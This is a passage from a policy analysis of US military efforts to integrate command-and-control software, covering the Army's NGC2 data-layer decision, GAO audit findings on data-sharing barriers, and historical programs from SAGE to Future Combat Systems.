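| Transport | Moves data between users by radio and satellite | Links that work both within and beyond line of sight |

Each layer has its own program manager. GAO reports that in October 2025 the Army reorganized many of its separate program offices to match the layers. This matters because offices that buy complete systems have little reason to insist on interfaces within them.

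In 2025 the Army paid two teams to build rival software prototypes. Anduril, a US defense company, worked with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Lockheed Martin and partners including Raft, Amazon Web Services and Rune worked with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, according to Lockheed Martin's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*. Army officials told GAO that they wanted every unit to have the same data capabilities, even if units chose different software for different situations.

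On June 22, 2026, after ten months of trials, the Army ended the contest over the data layer by choosing a common one for both divisions and putting Anduril in charge of it (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril's Lattice software handles data near the front, and Palantir's Foundry handles data in the cloud. Raft supplies the registries of available data and the tools that transform data and let applications query it in place.

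DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported that Lockheed would keep leading the work with the 25th Infantry Division, adapting applications, algorithms and hardware and helping install the data layer of its rival, Anduril. Zach Kramer, who leads Anduril's mission command work, said the two divisions have different needs and that "nothing is one-size-fits-all". He has an interest in describing the result as a partnership, but the division of labor he described is what supporters of common standards predict.

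The later work of Lockheed's partners is better evidence. Raft moved from Lockheed's team into the common data layer. Rune was one of nine companies that received Army application contracts in October, worth $93.6 million in total for one year, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). When complete platforms compete, the losing team's suppliers usually lose too. Here at least two found work on the winning side, which suggests that the Army could judge them separately from Lockheed.

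Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported that by the summer of 2026, NGC2 had brought together more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors around Lattice, for tasks from radio communications to drone operations. These counts reveal little about how much soldiers use each application, and the Army excludes vendors that fail its security requirements. Still, a program with dozens of suppliers in its first large trial is far from being a single product.

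### The Air Force and Navy programs

The Air Force has gone further than the Army in leaving existing systems in place. Its battle network links sensors, weapons and logistics across roughly 50 programs of record, according to *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader* (Blumenstein, 2025). The office in charge has some teams that plan each technical layer across the network and others that fit weapon systems together for particular missions, according to *C3BM celebrates third year with innovation, integration* (Brown).

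Small programs for single functions fit easily into such a network. In a 2025 trial in Las Vegas, teams designed AI services for one job, matching an identified target with the best available weapon. Blumenstein reports that only some of the courses of action the software generated were viable. The officer who described the trial expected better results from a longer and more deliberate coding effort. Such failures are easier to contain when a tool has one job, because the Air Force can discard it without losing the map or the data.

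Coordination on this scale takes a large organization. The office began in 2022 with about 200 staff and a budget of around $250 million. By August 2025 it had thousands of employees and a budget of several billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says*. Some of that growth came from four existing divisions that the Air Force moved into the office with their programs, so the figures don't show what coordination alone costs.

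The effort continued after Brig. Gen. Jason Voorheis took over the office in 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $1.04 billion to research and develop the core of the network, the Advanced Battle Management System (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). That is about the same as the previous year's request of more than $1 billion, so the service has not scaled the effort back in favor of a ready-made platform.

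The Navy's Project Overmatch works on getting data from one ship to another. Adm. Michael Gilday, then the Navy's top officer, compared it to a phone that switches from Wi-Fi to a mobile network when its owner leaves the house. He said software decides which data are most important and which path they should take, Defense Daily reported. The Navy tested the system with the eight ships of the *Carl Vinson* carrier strike group in 2023. It later extended the system to more strike groups and began connecting some allies, according to Defense Daily's *Project Overmatch Expands To Other Carrier Groups, Ally Connections*.

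DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in April 2025 Adm. James Kilby, then acting chief of naval operations, said Overmatch was essential to linking hundreds of crewed and uncrewed vessels, part of a plan with a 2027 deadline. Public accounts of its progress in 2026 are scarce. The approach Gilday described supports the forecast in one respect, because the Navy chose to build on its existing networks instead of replacing them. But it mostly addresses the transport layer, so a message can arrive by the best available path and still use a category that the receiving program doesn't recognize.

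### The rules on the side of open interfaces

Supporters of common standards can also point to the law. In 2016 Congress required major defense programs approved from 2019 on to use a modular open systems approach as far as practicable, which means building systems from parts with published interfaces. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a fiscal 2027 defense spending bill that, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), mandates the same approach. Committee approval is an early stage, so the vote shows what some lawmakers want more than what the Pentagon must do.

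A 2021 memo from the deputy secretary of defense set out five "data decrees" on how the Pentagon would keep ownership of its data while sharing them as widely as possible. CDO Magazine quotes Radha Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's AI office in 2024, as saying that the office's Open DAGIR scheme builds on that memo. The name stands for Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories.

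Open DAGIR is a way of buying software. The government pays for shared infrastructure, licenses applications that run on it, and holds competitions to test new products and expand the ones that work. Companies operate the underlying software, the government keeps its rights to the data, and other companies can build applications that use those data. CDAO's *Open DAGIR* describes the scheme as "by construction, not about a single company or product". When the scheme started in 2024, however, officials wanted to build on Palantir's technology while protecting other contractors' intellectual property, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Anduril later won a $100 million award for a tactical data mesh, software that passes data quickly between networks and organizations, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril Secures $100M Award to Scale Tactical Data Mesh System* (2024). CDAO said it had spent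 three years on a prototype meant to help the services' older systems exchange data.

The AI office also changed its plan for the data layer. In 2023 it began work on a data integration layer, a system to connect data sources in different environments. After a change of leadership, officials described the layer as a computing environment that connects data where they already are. They told GAO that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer. The office's own experiments gave it some reason for confidence. In one, it joined two large data systems so that planners could see the logistics problems in a course of action at once, and several combatant commands have since adopted the result.

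The office held that position in early 2025. A year later, under Stanley, it was promoting MSS as a single interface and its War Data Platform as a "single source of truth". Both could run on federated data, so Stanley has not strictly reversed the earlier policy. But what the office has since asked Congress to fund is better evidence of where the Pentagon is heading than its 2025 position.

The rules have also been weaker in practice than on paper. GAO reported in January 2025 that several acquisition programs had not taken full advantage of modular open architecture, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little incentive to plan for it. A program manager has to spend money and time on a clean interface now, while the savings come years later, when someone else wants to replace a part. Legal mandates make the forecast possible, but they have existed long enough that their effect should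 be visible by now, and so far it is modest.

### Is a federation around one company's software a platform?

NGC2 is hard to classify because it has many vendors but one company's software at its center. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, quotes Anduril's position that "No single company should control every element" of the Army's command-and-control stack. However, a company that controls only the data layer controls the element that all the others depend on. If Anduril changed how Lattice represents a vehicle, every other vendor would have to adapt. If Anduril also sold a planning tool, its engineers would know about the change first.

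Palantir's involvement further blurs the distinction between a single platform and common standards. The company built MSS, and it describes the common baseline as Foundry in the cloud and Lattice at the tactical level. It may well play a major role whichever approach the Pentagon takes.

Here too, the test is how easily the customer can drop a supplier. In a real federation, the customer could replace the data layer and keep most of the applications, because they depend on published interfaces and a data model that the customer controls. On a platform, the applications depend on the vendor's tools and ontology, so replacing the data layer means rebuilding them. By this test, a government-owned layer could behave like a platform if only its supplier knew how to run it, and a private one could behave like a federation if its interfaces were complete and stable.

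The Army has begun something close to this experiment. In June it decided to put Anduril's data layer into the 25th Infantry Division, which had been using Lockheed's system. Kramer said Anduril had already started and hoped to finish by the end of the year, DefenseScoop reported. If Lockheed's applications for that division work on a rival's data layer after about six months, then replacing the center of such a system is feasible, at least early on. But the estimate is Anduril's own, and the division's software was a prototype less than a year old. The same change could take far longer in a system that had been in use for five years, with dozens of applications and thousands of trained soldiers. The Army would also be replacing the current leader, which would have much less reason to help than it had in 2026.

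On present evidence, NGC2 is a single data platform with separate applications on top. The Army has consolidated the data layer, where agreement is most valuable, and kept competition among applications, where units' needs differ most. The design is sensible, and it is closer to this forecast than to the previous one because staff can work in tools from many companies. That would change if the company supplying the data layer began to replace the others' applications with its own.

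### What its supporters expect, and what would settle it

Supporters of common standards expect NGC2's arrangement to spread. The Army's corps and divisions would share a data layer, applications would change every year or two, and the Air Force's network, the Navy's ships and allied systems would be connected without being replaced. Supporters seldom say when this will happen. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that it lacked the schedule and cost estimates to judge whether this is realistic. Anduril's contract runs for up to five years, so around 2031 the Army will have to decide whether to open the data layer to competition.

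Some evidence will come much sooner, because the nine application contracts last one year and the Army will have to renew them or choose other suppliers by autumn 2027. If it replaces an application with a competitor's without moving soldiers' data by hand or paying Anduril for major changes, the layers work as intended. If it renews all nine because replacing any of them would disrupt the rest, the interfaces are not working as intended. The 25th Infantry Division's new data layer should provide evidence earlier, if the Army reports how many of the division's applications needed rewriting.

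The connection between NGC2 and MSS will matter most for the Pentagon as a whole. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is the first corps due to receive the expanded data layer, and its commanders will have to work with a combatant command that uses MSS. Under common standards, an officer could update a target in either system and see the change in the other, with its details intact. If I Corps has to open MSS accounts to get useful data, or if it sends data to MSS and gets little back, the forecast will have been wrong at the level where joint commanders make decisions.

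## The case that fragmentation will last

People who expect fragmentation to last doubt the first two forecasts' assumption that data will move once the software allows it. When I Corps links its data layer to a command that uses MSS, the engineers may finish in weeks and then wait months for someone to decide which records to share. The organizations that own military data have separate budgets, legal powers and reasons for secrecy, which better software does not change.

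Nobody in the Pentagon campaigns for fragmentation, so this forecast has no advocate like Stanley. The best evidence for it comes from auditors who want integration to succeed and have no commercial interest in the outcome.

### What the auditors found

GAO spent more than two years on its April 2025 report. The auditors read the Pentagon's plans for CJADC2, including classified ones, and interviewed officials from the services, the Joint Staff, the AI office and all 11 combatant commands. They then checked whether the effort had measurable goals and whether anyone measured progress towards them. These checks test how well the Pentagon manages CJADC2, but not how much data moves between systems.

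Since 2020 the CJADC2 team had produced seven kinds of planning document, but the auditors found that none contained a framework for guiding investment or tracking progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. Air Force officials and some at the commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Indo-Pacific Command wanted to know which capabilities to prioritize, given the many approaches to the same problem. The Pentagon had asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025.

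The report lists large data-sharing projects at eight of the commands:

| Command | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Collaborative Partner Environment | Secure sharing with allies and partners |
| Indo-Pacific | Joint Fires Network | A common target picture and tools for planning strikes across services and partners |
| European | Mission Partner Environment | Data sharing with allies and partners in the command's region |
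| Northern | AI-based decision-support system | Anticipating, monitoring and responding to threats in the command's region |
| Space | Joint Communications System | Combining data from certain space systems |
| Special Operations | Mission Command Systems/Common Operational Picture | A worldwide picture for special operations |
| Transportation | Logistics data dashboard | Current transport and logistics information |
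| Strategic | Global Data Integration | Data, analytics and communications services for other commands and the services |

Central Command and European Command were each building a way to share data with partners, and at least three commands had their own picture of events. Some of this separation is reasonable, since a satellite operator and a cargo planner need different displays. The list also dates from before MSS reached every command, so MSS may have taken over some of this work.

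The military still builds tools locally, though. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical specialists who built apps at Transportation Command during the Iran war. If those apps draw on MSS data, they are a sign that the platform is working well, but if each keeps its own copy of the data, the command has dozens of new small systems to connect.

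### How the barriers work

Companies' closed interfaces account for part of the problem, but most of the barriers in the report come from rules and incentives inside governments.

Classification divides data among separate networks before any program can read them. Command-and-control data tend to be highly classified because they show where forces are and can reveal how American intelligence found the enemy. If a secret satellite image shows a launcher truck and a top-secret intercept identifies its unit, a record combining the two is marked top secret, so an officer with only a secret clearance can't open it. The better the software gets at combining sources, the fewer people are allowed to read the result, unless someone prepares a version with the sensitive part removed.

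The military departments can classify their own data but lack the authority to arrange its transfer between classification levels. Officials told GAO that this causes some of the longest delays. They also described a database that is critical to the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States but is marked off-limits to all foreigners, so Australia and Britain can't use it. The CJADC2 team's leaders said such problems were outside their responsibility, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution.

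Money creates a different obstacle, because each service tends to pay for its own needs first. Suppose the Air Force could spend $10 million to add an interface to a radar, which would save the Army $30 million. The Pentagon would gain $20 million overall, but the Air Force would lose $10 million, so someone above both services would have to order the change or pay for it.

In February 2026 GAO asked Congress to give the Pentagon's chief technology officer more authority over the military services by letting the officer certify their research and development budgets. The military departments objected that further limits "would restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Pentagon and Services Need to Get on Same Page*. The proposal covers all research, not only command systems. The same audit found that the technology officer may not be using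 existing powers effectively, so weak leadership may cause some of the fragmentation that seems to come from the services' independence.

Intelligence agencies also have reason to withhold data to protect their sources. The precise location of an enemy launcher may reveal which satellite or intercepted radio produced it. If the enemy works this out and changes its behavior, the agency loses the source after the commander has already benefited. The American intelligence community has 18 organizations with their own security requirements and legal authorities, and GAO found that it often does not provide its data to the wider Pentagon. Commands then have to work within the agencies' restrictions, which takes staff and time they may not have during a fast operation.

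### Australia, Japan and the record neither can see

A lack of data-sharing agreements between allies is another barrier, and no American official can remove it. Officials at the combatant commands gave the auditors the example of Australia and Japan. Even if the United States has a data-sharing agreement with each country, American staff cannot put both in the same network unless the two have also agreed to share data with each other. The officials used the example to explain the rule, and the report does not state that the two countries lack such an agreement.

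Suppose a Japanese radar tracks a ship and an Australian aircraft photographs it. Each country shares its data only with the United States. American analysts combine the track and the photograph into one record that gives the ship's position and identity. Only the United States may see that record, because neither ally has cleared its data for the other. Staff can write a separate version for each ally, but that is swivel-chair work again.

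The number of agreements needed grows faster than the number of partners. With ten partners, the United States needs ten agreements, but the partners need 45 among themselves, one for each pair. That figure overstates the problem in Europe, where NATO members share common security rules, but is more realistic in the Pacific, where most American alliances are bilateral.

The fullest public account of the networks is *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), by the Pentagon's inspector general. Its main finding is that the Pentagon was still sharing classified information with allies through many bilateral networks, though officials removed much of the detail before publication.

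These networks protect data at the boundary. Anyone who gets onto one can generally see what is there, so each group of countries needs its own. The CJADC2 plan calls for "data-centric" security. Each record would carry tags specifying who may open it, and the system would check every request against them, so one network could serve many groups. The Pentagon chose an Air Force project, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), to do this across the department.

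The evaluators found that SABRE had no clear standard for what its first usable release must do. The Pentagon also had no standard for the tags the system needs to determine which allies may read a record. The evaluators concluded that the technology was outpacing policy. Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each developing a single interface to connect the partner networks in their regions, so by mid-2025 the Pentagon had at least three projects to end the separation between partner networks.

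Some of these institutional problems are easier to fix than they sound. The evaluators also criticized the lack of a common method for judging the risks of such networks, and the Pentagon approved one in March 2025, before they had finished. DoD OIG closed that recommendation but left two others open, on SABRE's release standard and on tagging, though officials had agreed to both. But tags only record a country's permission, so they would not get Japan's data to Australia unless Japan agreed.

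Separate environments for partners still had a market in late 2026. Harper (2026), in *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces*, reported that a contractor had tested such a system in a Pacific exercise. The system comes with its own cloud hardware, data services and command applications.

### Why AI could make the disputes worse

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a more general reason to expect friction. Their 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to nearby houses to accept in destroying it.

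Machine learning makes prediction easier, which should make the data and judgment used with it more valuable as AI spreads. But good data and clear judgment may be scarce in war, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect "organizational friction, and chronic controversy" as a result.

The two works make it fairly easy to predict that command software will stay fragmented, though neither makes that forecast. A service whose sensors produce rare data has more bargaining power when every AI tool needs that data. Judgment is even harder to share than data. Software that ranks a jet above a rocket battery needs a weight for speed and another for the risk to civilians. With separate tools, the Army, the Air Force and an ally can each set those weights differently without anyone having to notice the disagreement, but a joint tool would require them to settle it.

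The 2020 paper also contains an argument for integration. If commanders can state their judgment precisely in advance, one decision at the top can apply to thousands of cases, which favors central control. Fragmentation is more likely where judgment depends on local detail, as Goldfarb and Lindsay expect it will in most military operations.

One of their predictions has had mixed results. They expected AI to do best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In the Pentagon, however, MSS grew first in intelligence and targeting, and Stanley names logistics data as the weak point. Those data exist, but they are spread among procurement offices, supply agencies and private companies. This suggests that who owns the data can matter more than how much there is, which is a stronger argument for fragmentation than the original theory provides.

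The theory is also dated in treating AI as prediction, because language models now draft plans and compare options, which comes closer to judgment. Lindsay (2023) joked in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". That no longer holds after the Iran war, in which MSS helped American forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession. His claim that militaries adopting AI would add more formal procedures to support it holds up better. The Pentagon's efforts to free its data in 2026 have so far added a new board, an appeals process and a set of catalogs.

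### The reply: orders and automation

The simplest reply is that MSS reached every combatant command without the framework that the auditors thought necessary. The product's popularity and a war did more for integration than seven kinds of planning document. This counts strongly against the view that institutions must agree before tools can merge. It is weaker evidence about the barriers that matter most here, because an American with the right clearance can use MSS without any change in the rules on who may see what. Work with allies seems to be at an early stage. The Pentagon is working with a few NATO and Asian countries and with the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that the aim was to learn what these partners need and to spare them the Pentagon's own mistakes, Defense One reported.

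Pentagon leaders have also changed the rules on data access within the department, where a reluctant data owner could previously block a request by delaying. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. The AI office may now order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days to the technology officer, who can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary.

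The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive only non-statutory requirements. Data releases must still follow security guidelines. The order gives intelligence data "parallel treatment", but Hegseth's authority does not extend to agencies outside his department, such as the CIA, or to allied governments. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, argues in a 2026 paper that top-down directives like this one set deadlines without resolving long-standing gaps in how the services buy technology.

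The services also still write their own plans. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* adopts a "decentralized, domain-driven approach" and lists the department-wide data strategy for 2026 as "pending". Decentralized ownership is compatible with common standards, but only if those standards are issued.

Automation is a newer answer to the classification problem. MSS already helps staff prepare requests to release intelligence to allies. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now make with outdated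 tools. In his memo, Feinberg blames the current process for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", much as the auditors had.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over-classification and the stovepipes that keep organizations from sharing information. But he warned that it could make errors faster, and that an adversary might exploit an ally's weaker security to get information it could not get from American systems. Even a system that classified information perfectly would not make another country consent to sharing or an intelligence agency willing to risk a source. It would mostly remove restrictions that nobody really wanted, and the public evidence does not show what share of all restrictions those are.

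### What the Pentagon has done about the recommendations

In 2025 GAO asked the Pentagon for a framework to guide and measure CJADC2 investments, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan for addressing the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first. It said a portfolio review process begun in 2024 would let the secretary judge whether investments matched CJADC2's goals, and it cited the same process in response to the request for a plan. It also admitted that it had no department-wide repository for lessons. GAO still listed all three recommendations as open in July 2026, which means it had not confirmed any action, though the Pentagon may have taken some.

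The January strategy does part of this. It provides a form of measurement by requiring the AI office to rank projects by speed and impact and to report monthly. But a project can score well on speed and usage without exchanging any data with other projects. The Barrier Removal Board can deal with obstacles as offices bring them forward, but the auditors wanted a comprehensive assessment. Feinberg's order to make MSS a program of record chose one product and did not give commands a test they could apply to the rest of their software.

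### Where the answer will show

Within the Pentagon, the most useful evidence would be the record of refused data requests. If data owners refuse few requests and the technology officer overturns most refusals within weeks, the barriers between services were mainly habits, and this forecast is wrong about them. A long queue of disputes at the deputy secretary's office would suggest that the seven-day rule only moved them to a higher level. The Pentagon hasn't published these figures, but GAO could ask for them when it next reviews its recommendations.

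The number of separate partner networks is a harder test. The forecast would be much weaker if, by the end of 2027, SABRE or a successor had replaced several of them and officers from different allied countries were working from the same tagged records. But MSS could keep growing while allied officers still waited for someone to prepare a version that could be released to them. Integration would then extend only as far as American authority, and a coalition would still fight with fragmented tools.

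## How earlier forecasts of integrated command turned out

The United States has been trying to build integrated command systems since the early 1950s. In its 2025 audit of CJADC2, GAO wrote that the Pentagon's efforts to connect systems or build unified networks "have often been unsuccessful" and that the department had usually put the performance of each weapon ahead of how weapons would connect. But auditors see more troubled programs than healthy ones, so this finding needs checking against individual cases, including successful ones.

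### SAGE, a working system for a fading threat

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when American radars had little chance of spotting a low-flying bomber. George Valley, a physicist at MIT, led an Air Force committee that proposed placing radars close together and sending their data over telephone lines to a computer, which would track the bombers and direct fighters towards them. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up to develop the system, several computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he asked to test the idea on their machines.

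In 1953 Valley and Jay Forrester, whose MIT team had built a fast experimental computer, proposed a network of radars and computers that would form "a complete air situation" and guide weapons. The Air Force called it the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). Engineers first built a small version around Cape Cod that could track 48 aircraft, and the Air Force tested it with its own bombers. In the first series of tests, 62 fighters took off against 50 bombers and made 24 successful interceptions. By 1957 the system could guide fighters to almost every attacker, unless too many came at once.

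The first center opened in July 1958, and the full network of 27 centers was ready in 1963. IBM, which built the computers, gives the usual cost estimate as about $8 billion, and Lincoln Laboratory says the project cost more than the Manhattan Project. But the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by 1963 the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, which made SAGE's value questionable. The Air Force kept parts of it running into the early 1980s.

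SAGE did what its designers had forecast. Its computers combined data from many radars, worked out which aircraft and missiles to use, and sent steering instructions to fighters. It had therefore reached the level of joint recommendations, and some automated action, more than sixty years ago. But it did one job for one service against one kind of enemy, while CJADC2 would have to do many jobs using systems with many owners.

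### Link 16, a modest promise kept

The US military began developing the system behind Link 16 in the 1970s to let aircraft, ships and ground units exchange positions, identities and orders over a radio network that is hard to jam. Its terminals send messages from a fixed catalog, so a fighter and a destroyer can share a track even if their software is otherwise incompatible.

Link 16 took decades to spread but is now widely used on bases, vehicles, aircraft and ships, according to Defense One's *Connect everything?* (2023). It also carries much of the data linking American air and missile defenses, and MSS can use it to send a strike order to an aircraft. Link 16's total cost is hard to work out for comparison with SAGE's because the services and allies bought terminals for their own equipment over many years.

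Link 16 has lasted partly because its designers limited what it carries, but it hasn't ended incompatibility. Ian Eishen of Aalyria, a communications company, told Defense One that manufacturers often use proprietary technology in their radios and antennas, which makes them hard to connect. Aalyria offers software to solve this problem, so Eishen has an interest in describing it as serious.

### Network-centric warfare and the Global Information Grid

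In January 1998 Vice Adm. Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a Pentagon technical adviser, published the best-known case for what they called network-centric warfare. They argued that a networked force shares more information, so its commanders understand the situation better, which lets them decide faster and get more combat power from the same forces.

T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, criticized their article in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He took them to be predicting dominance so complete that enemies would have to submit, and he objected to their use of business studies as evidence. A retailer that keeps losing to a better-informed rival will eventually close its stores, but a losing army may scatter, hide and go on fighting.

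The theory is hard to judge because it specified no product, price or date. It also left open whether everyone would join one network or separate networks would link up when needed, and today's forecasts differ on much the same question. Cebrowski later ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, and in its *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* he called progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging", but he was judging his own idea. Both wars went on for years against enemies with far poorer networks, which is strong evidence against the prediction that Hammes attributed to him.

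The Global Information Grid was the Pentagon's attempt to build the network that the theory required. Officials began investing in it in the late 1990s and wanted something like a private internet, where users almost anywhere could get data on demand. They planned for most weapons and information systems to join eventually by following common standards, so the grid is the closest historical match for the forecast that many tools will be joined that way.

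GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported that the estimate for the core network had risen from at least $21 billion through 2010 to about $34 billion through 2011. The extra year can explain only a small part of the increase. The auditors found that nobody was clearly in charge. The Pentagon's chief information officer led the effort, but the services and defense agencies chose their own investments and could largely ignore the grid's goals. Some of the offices building the grid did not clearly understand what it was.

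The Pentagon finished adding fiber-optic capacity between its bases, but in 2009 it cancelled the new communications satellites that were supposed to extend the grid to forces on the move. Its networks kept growing after that but did not become the single grid that officials had described.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army tried the opposite approach in Future Combat Systems (FCS). In 2003 it set out to design a family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles together with the network that would join them, rather than connect equipment it already had. It planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force. The vehicles could be light because crews who knew where the enemy was would need less armor.

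GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) shows how far the program moved from its first estimates:

| | 2003 estimate | 2009 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, in 2009 dollars | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Time from start of development to first operational use | 7 years 6 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Software | 34 million lines of code | More than 114 million lines |
| Critical technologies mature by | 2006 | 2009 |

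After six years and about $18 billion, the Army still didn't know whether the concept would work. The Pentagon cancelled the program in June 2009. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had argued that the vehicle designs ignored the lessons of close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. An Army task force then dropped the assumption that better information could make up for thinner armor.

RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, traces many of the program's problems to its start. In 2001 the Army halved the time for developing concepts and requirements, and it set most of the requirements before engineers had analyzed their feasibility. The Army would not compromise on its requirement that the vehicles be light enough for a C-130 transport plane, although experts had warned against setting the weight limit so close to the aircraft's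 maximum load.

FCS is an imperfect test of command software because the vehicles caused many of its problems, but key parts of the network were also late. The Pentagon approved limited production of some leftover radios, sensors and robots for existing brigades, though it acknowledged that they were immature and unreliable.

### "Every sensor to every shooter"

The Pentagon returned to the idea in 2019 with the slogan "every sensor to every shooter". The U.S. Air Force's *Kendall Outlines 'Operational Imperatives'* describes the aim as a "joint and universal command and control system" for nearly every level of command. The concept's first real-world test, late that year, joined Air Force and Navy aircraft, a destroyer and an Army air defense unit in a homeland defense scenario. Until then it had existed mostly in slides and an animated demonstration, according to I-Connect007's *Air Force,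 Navy, Army Conduct First 'Real World' Test*.

Air Force leaders soon lost confidence in the universal version. In January 2022 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said he did not think a "grand solution" would be affordable or easy to achieve on a realistic timescale, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He later dismissed the early experiments as demonstrations of "what cool thing you could do" that produced nothing commanders could rely on in combat.

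In September 2023 Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who worked on the Air Force's part of the project, told Defense One that trying to connect everything was "a bit of a fool's errand". He said information is valuable only for what someone can accomplish with it. His colleague Brig. Gen. Luke Cropsey wanted planners to start with a particular target and specify what had to happen, how fast and with what information. By then the Air Force had narrowed its work to six problems that commanders considered critical.

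The smaller goals produced results. Cropsey said in July 2023 that the Air Force and Navy had been able to move applications between their systems since that spring, according to Breaking Defense's *'Network-centric' security 'killing us' on JADC2 initiatives*. Around the same time, he argued that flexible networking across the armed forces was possible despite repeated failures, as Shephard Media's *US can win networking fight, says air force battle management boss* reported. Cropsey had an interest in saying so because he was responsible for making the networking work, but he could point to a result.

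### How much the record predicts

How often past attempts succeeded depends heavily on what counts as success. The table leaves out network-centric warfare because it was a theory with nothing to deliver.

| Attempt | Did its sponsors get what they forecast? | Did forces use a substantial part? |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Yes, but the main threat had changed | Yes, for about 20 years |
| Link 16 | Yes, slowly | Yes, and they still do |
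| Global Information Grid | No | Yes, the fiber network |
| Future Combat Systems | No | Very little |
| Every sensor to every shooter | No, the Air Force narrowed the goal | Yes, shared applications |

Two of the five attempts delivered what their sponsors had forecast. Only Link 16 counts as a success if a system also has to meet the main threat when it arrives, while four count if delivering a useful part is enough. Laplace's rule, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives estimated success rates of 43 percent under the first definition, 29 percent under the second and 71 percent under the third. The choice of definition therefore affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

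The five cases are not fully independent. The Army's FCS network needed a new family of military radios that was also part of the Global Information Grid, so a delay to those radios hurt both programs. All five cases are American and well known, and small systems that worked rarely get a history or an audit.

The differences between the cases are more useful than the percentage. The builders of SAGE and Link 16 could specify which data had to move, between whom and for what purpose. Those behind the grid and the 2019 slogan wanted general connectivity and never set a limit. FCS had a clear boundary, the brigade, but the Army tried to invent almost everything inside it at once. Five cases are weak evidence for a pattern, but this one has a plausible mechanism, since engineers can test whether a defined exchange of data works.

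By that comparison, targeting in MSS looks more like SAGE, because it is a defined sequence of tasks that people already carry out in one program. Bringing all command software into MSS looks more like the Global Information Grid.

### What is different now

The biggest difference is that MSS is already in daily use, with more than 100,000 users, and has been used in a war. Supporters of the earlier programs extrapolated from a theory, a demonstration or a list of requirements. Only SAGE had comparable evidence before it expanded, from the tests around Cape Cod. MSS's record of use is a good reason to expect it to do better than the base rate, at least in the work it already does.

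Commercial software also removes some of the technical risk that earlier programs faced. SAGE's engineers had to develop reliable computer memory and invent much of programming, and the Army began FCS with critical technologies it didn't expect to mature for three years. A command can now try a working product before buying more of it. But the Global Information Grid's main problem was who had authority over budgets, which commercial software doesn't solve. MSS is better placed than the grid was because one office runs it, though the services still plan much of their own software.

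Engineers can update cloud-hosted software for all connected users at once, whereas SAGE needed a 250-ton computer at every direction center. But cloud platforms depend on a working connection. Kendall warned in 2022 that disrupted communications would force commanders to pass many decisions down to lower levels, where a distant cloud may be out of reach. An enemy who could cut those links would be as much of a problem for a cloud platform as missiles were for SAGE.

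Language models make it cheaper to write code and connect data formats, which would have helped with the 114 million lines of code in the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) program. They would not have solved the program's problem of making a heavily armored vehicle light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft to carry.

These differences make complete failure less likely than it was in 2003, but they do less to prevent delays or cuts in scope. FCS's planned date for first operational use slipped by almost five years during six years of work, the grid's estimate rose by more than half, and the Air Force narrowed its universal goal within about four years. This record supports a forecast of delay and reduced scope more strongly than a forecast of collapse.

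### Today's dated forecasts

The dates below come from organizations that run, fund or sell the systems concerned, so they are closer to targets than to neutral predictions.

| Date | Target | Set by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Put Anduril's data layer into the 25th Infantry Division | Anduril | Work had begun by June |
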